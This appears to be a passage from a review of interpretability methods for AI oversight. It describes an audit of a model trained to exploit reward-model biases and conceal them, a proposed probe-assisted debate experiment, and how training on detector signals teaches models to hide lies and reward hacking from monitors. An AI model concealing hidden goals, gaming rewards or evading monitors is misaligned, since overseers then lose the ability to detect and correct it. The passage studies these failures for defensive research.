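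Simpler tools avoid some of these problems because they do not generate free text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe one such tool, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It uses a fixed calculation at each layer to list the concepts a model represents there. In their tests, it was better than earlier versions at finding the intermediate results a model used in its reasoning, but they present the work as preliminary.

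### Searching for a hidden goal

An audit is a more demanding test, because the auditor does not know what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

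An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour. The researchers gave it different combinations of tools in different runs, including conversation with the model, a search of its training data, dictionary learning and the autoencoder. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models, not just notice the chocolate.

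Agents with the autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Typically, an agent would ask for a recipe, see chocolate where it didn't belong, and read explanations that linked the choice to known reward-model biases. Dictionary learning did not reliably help. It found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the biases. The benefit of access to internals seems to depend heavily on the tool, which may explain why such access had not helped an AI auditor in work that *Telling FIBS* describes.

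The autoencoder added nothing when agents could search the model's pre-training documents, where searching worked well by itself. It also did not help agents find significantly more of the individual biases. The researchers had to choose the right layer, and they relied on earlier work that had located the relevant feature. Tools trained at a later layer described specific biases but not the hidden goal behind them. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, which earlier rules had undervalued. The change was reasonable, but it makes comparisons with earlier audits less informative.

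An auditor with this kind of evidence would have an advantage over one who saw only the recipe, the advice about doctors and the model's explanations for both, because the second auditor might take each response for an isolated mistake. However, the audit examined a finished model, and the agent's findings did not affect the model's reward.

### A test for debate

The debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues gave the judge only text. A small addition to their programming experiment would test whether internal evidence also helps the judge. The programming problems had reliable answers, and some debaters were open models, whose activations anyone can read. Two pairs of models would be enough to start with, one for which debate worked and one for which it failed.

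Researchers would first train a probe, on separate problems, to estimate whether the proposer's network represents its solution as correct. The judge would then assess the same new solutions under four conditions:

- The judge reads the debate.
- The judge reads the debate and sees the probe's estimate.
- The judge reads the debate and sees an estimate that really belongs to another problem.
- The judge sees the solution and the correct estimate but no debate.

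The third condition would show whether the judge's behaviour changes merely because it sees a number. The fourth is needed because the probe might be so accurate that the debate adds nothing. If the estimate raised accuracy from 80% to 85%, researchers would need about 900 problems in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They would need fewer if they compared verdicts problem by problem. The original experiment had 976 problems.

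Researchers should also report results separately for the cases in which the network was wrong. If the judge accepted more bad solutions with the probe than without it in these cases, the probe would be making errors the debaters share more credible. This would be a serious problem even if average accuracy rose.

Such an experiment would test whether the evidence helps a judge before the debaters can adapt to it. A second stage would train the debaters on the judge's verdicts while the judge still saw the first probe's estimates. A second probe, hidden from both the judge and the debaters, could then help show whether the first had become less accurate.

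### Training on a signal or keeping it as a check

Any signal that affects reward can train a model to satisfy the signal without doing what the overseer wanted. In Google's accidental training run, words about reward hacking became rarer, but hacking did not. Activations are also vulnerable, because training adjusts the weights that produce them. Cundy and Gleave show that the effect can be indirect. Their detector never assigned a reward itself, but it changed the labellers' choices, and the model learned from those. Showing an overseer a detector's warnings while she scores work is therefore a way of training the model on those warnings.

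A frozen copy, as in the Goodfire experiment, stops the model from evading detection by changing its own activations, and a penalty for drift limits its search for wording that the copy would fail to flag. Prepared responses restrict that search even more. All three remedies limit what the model can learn, which may be acceptable when the aim is to remove a few false claims but is a greater drawback when developers want a model to discover better ways of working.

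Keeping a tool out of training avoids this problem, but then the developer can't use it as a reward. Suppose one training run in five produces a deceptive model, and the tool catches 90% of those models without false alarms. If a developer discards every model it flags and starts again, the one she accepts has a 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%, chance of being deceptive. If the runs are independent, that probability stays the same however often she starts again. But if she keeps adjusting the training until the tool stops flagging models, she may select deceptive models that the tool misses.

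The reserved tool also needs different weaknesses from the one used in training. Suppose each of two detectors catches 80% of lies, and the model has learned to tell only those that the first misses. The second will still catch 80% of these lies if the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, but it may catch none if both rely on the same pattern in the activations. In the experiment by Cundy and Gleave, many lies that got past the detector still received higher scores than honest answers, so lowering the alarm threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms. A developer would have no reason to lower it unless she knew that the model had adapted.

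An overseer can also use internal evidence to correct the cause of a problem instead of rewarding the model when the problem is absent. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Explanations of its activations showed that it persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Developers can repair such data without rewarding the model for how its activations look. This works only when they can find a specific cause, and it doesn't fix faults that the tool misses. Repairs prompted by a model's written reasoning also leave missed faults in place.

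Anthropic is now putting more effort into uses of this kind. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that investigators need to know what a model was thinking when it did something harmful. Another is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.
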